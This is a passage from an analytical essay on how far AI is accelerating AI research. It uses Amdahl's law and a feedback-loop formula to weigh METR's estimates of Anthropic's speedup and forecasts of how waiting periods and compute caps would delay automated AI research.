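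Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design, shows how this can happen. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Coding activity rose 180 percent, so *s* is 2.8. Releases rose 30 percent, which fits if writing code was about 36 percent of the work. Even if coding then took no time at all, releases would rise by only 56 percent. This is the critical path again: after coding speeds up, the end date depends on the reviews, tests and decisions that come after it.

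Anthropic has met the same limit. Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a company filing reported in Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that people could not review the code fast enough as the amount grew. Managers can ease this kind of bottleneck by moving staff, changing what needs human review or letting AI do more of the checking, but they can't fix a shortage of chips by reorganizing.

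### How much AI speeds up AI research

Many observers expected AI to speed up AI research only a little in 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, didn't expect much acceleration either. By September, Anthropic had given a higher estimate of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, its published report on the model.

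METR investigated Anthropic for a few months with unusually deep access and published its conclusions by early November. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Mowshowitz says that the speedup shows clearly only when the data include models Anthropic hasn't released. With public models alone, a skeptic could still see one jump and an otherwise unchanged rate. That may explain why Epoch AI's public index looks steadier, though the index also tracks the best model from any company, and Anthropic could speed up without the frontier advancing as much.

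METR reported no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the published version. Outsiders can't check that analysis, which is the part most relevant to whether the speedup will last.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when an acceleration in AI progress would sustain itself. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help find better algorithms, but this loop sustains an acceleration only if each gain leads to a larger one. They calculate that one more point on Epoch AI's index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that the actual figure since coding agents appeared is 9 percent. In September they concluded that the loop was "not currently strong enough" but was getting stronger.

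A loop below the threshold still speeds things up. Suppose that extra chips and staff would by themselves produce growth of *g*, and that a fraction *f* of every gain comes back as a further gain. The total is *g* + *fg* + *f*²*g* and so on, which adds up to

*g* / (1 − *f*).

An *f* of one half doubles the pace, and a rough value of 9 out of 15, or 0.6, multiplies it by 2.5. So METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled can be right without the acceleration being self-sustaining. If *f* reached 1, the sum would have no limit and the loop would no longer need extra chips or staff to keep going.

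Several things could stop *f* from rising that far. People may still have to choose which ideas are worth testing, and experiments need compute no matter how clever the researcher is. Some improvements also run out. For example, a routine that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Economists have tried to measure how well extra researchers can replace missing compute, but the results are inconclusive. A reliable estimate would do much to settle the disagreement between the two views.

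### Which delays reach the end date

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modeled how Anthropic's 2026 measures would affect two milestones. One is a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that can fully automate AI research. The other can do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median delays:

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
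| --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

By contrast, the six-week pretraining delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days in the model, or about 6 percent of the delay's length, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The two kinds of delay differ in how they affect the critical path. While a training run waits, researchers keep improving the recipe with help from existing models, much as crews at the Cape tested the rest of the first Saturn V while its second stage was late. A waiting period delays the research itself, and does so again with every new model.

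These are medians from very wide distributions. The group also wants a much longer slowdown, so it has a reason to find Anthropic's measures too small. Its forecast for the first wait assumes that the rule applies throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development, but Anthropic calls the rule an experiment.

The largest effect in the group's work comes from reallocating compute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies use no more than 15 percent of their compute to make models more capable, starting in January 2027. Their example company uses 64 percent. They roughly estimate that the cap would delay a runaway acceleration by a year. The logarithm formula gives about seven or eight months for the same cut, but it covers only the direct loss of compute, not the slower progress in algorithms. Reallocating processors a company already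 owns is a management decision, but it works by changing the quantity that sets the pace in the second view.

One new report from METR moved the group's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher by about as much as Larsen and Dean think a strict cap would delay the milestone itself. In August 2026, before the report, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, gave even odds of reaching that milestone before 2029. Afterward, he and his co-authors all expected it in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows down.
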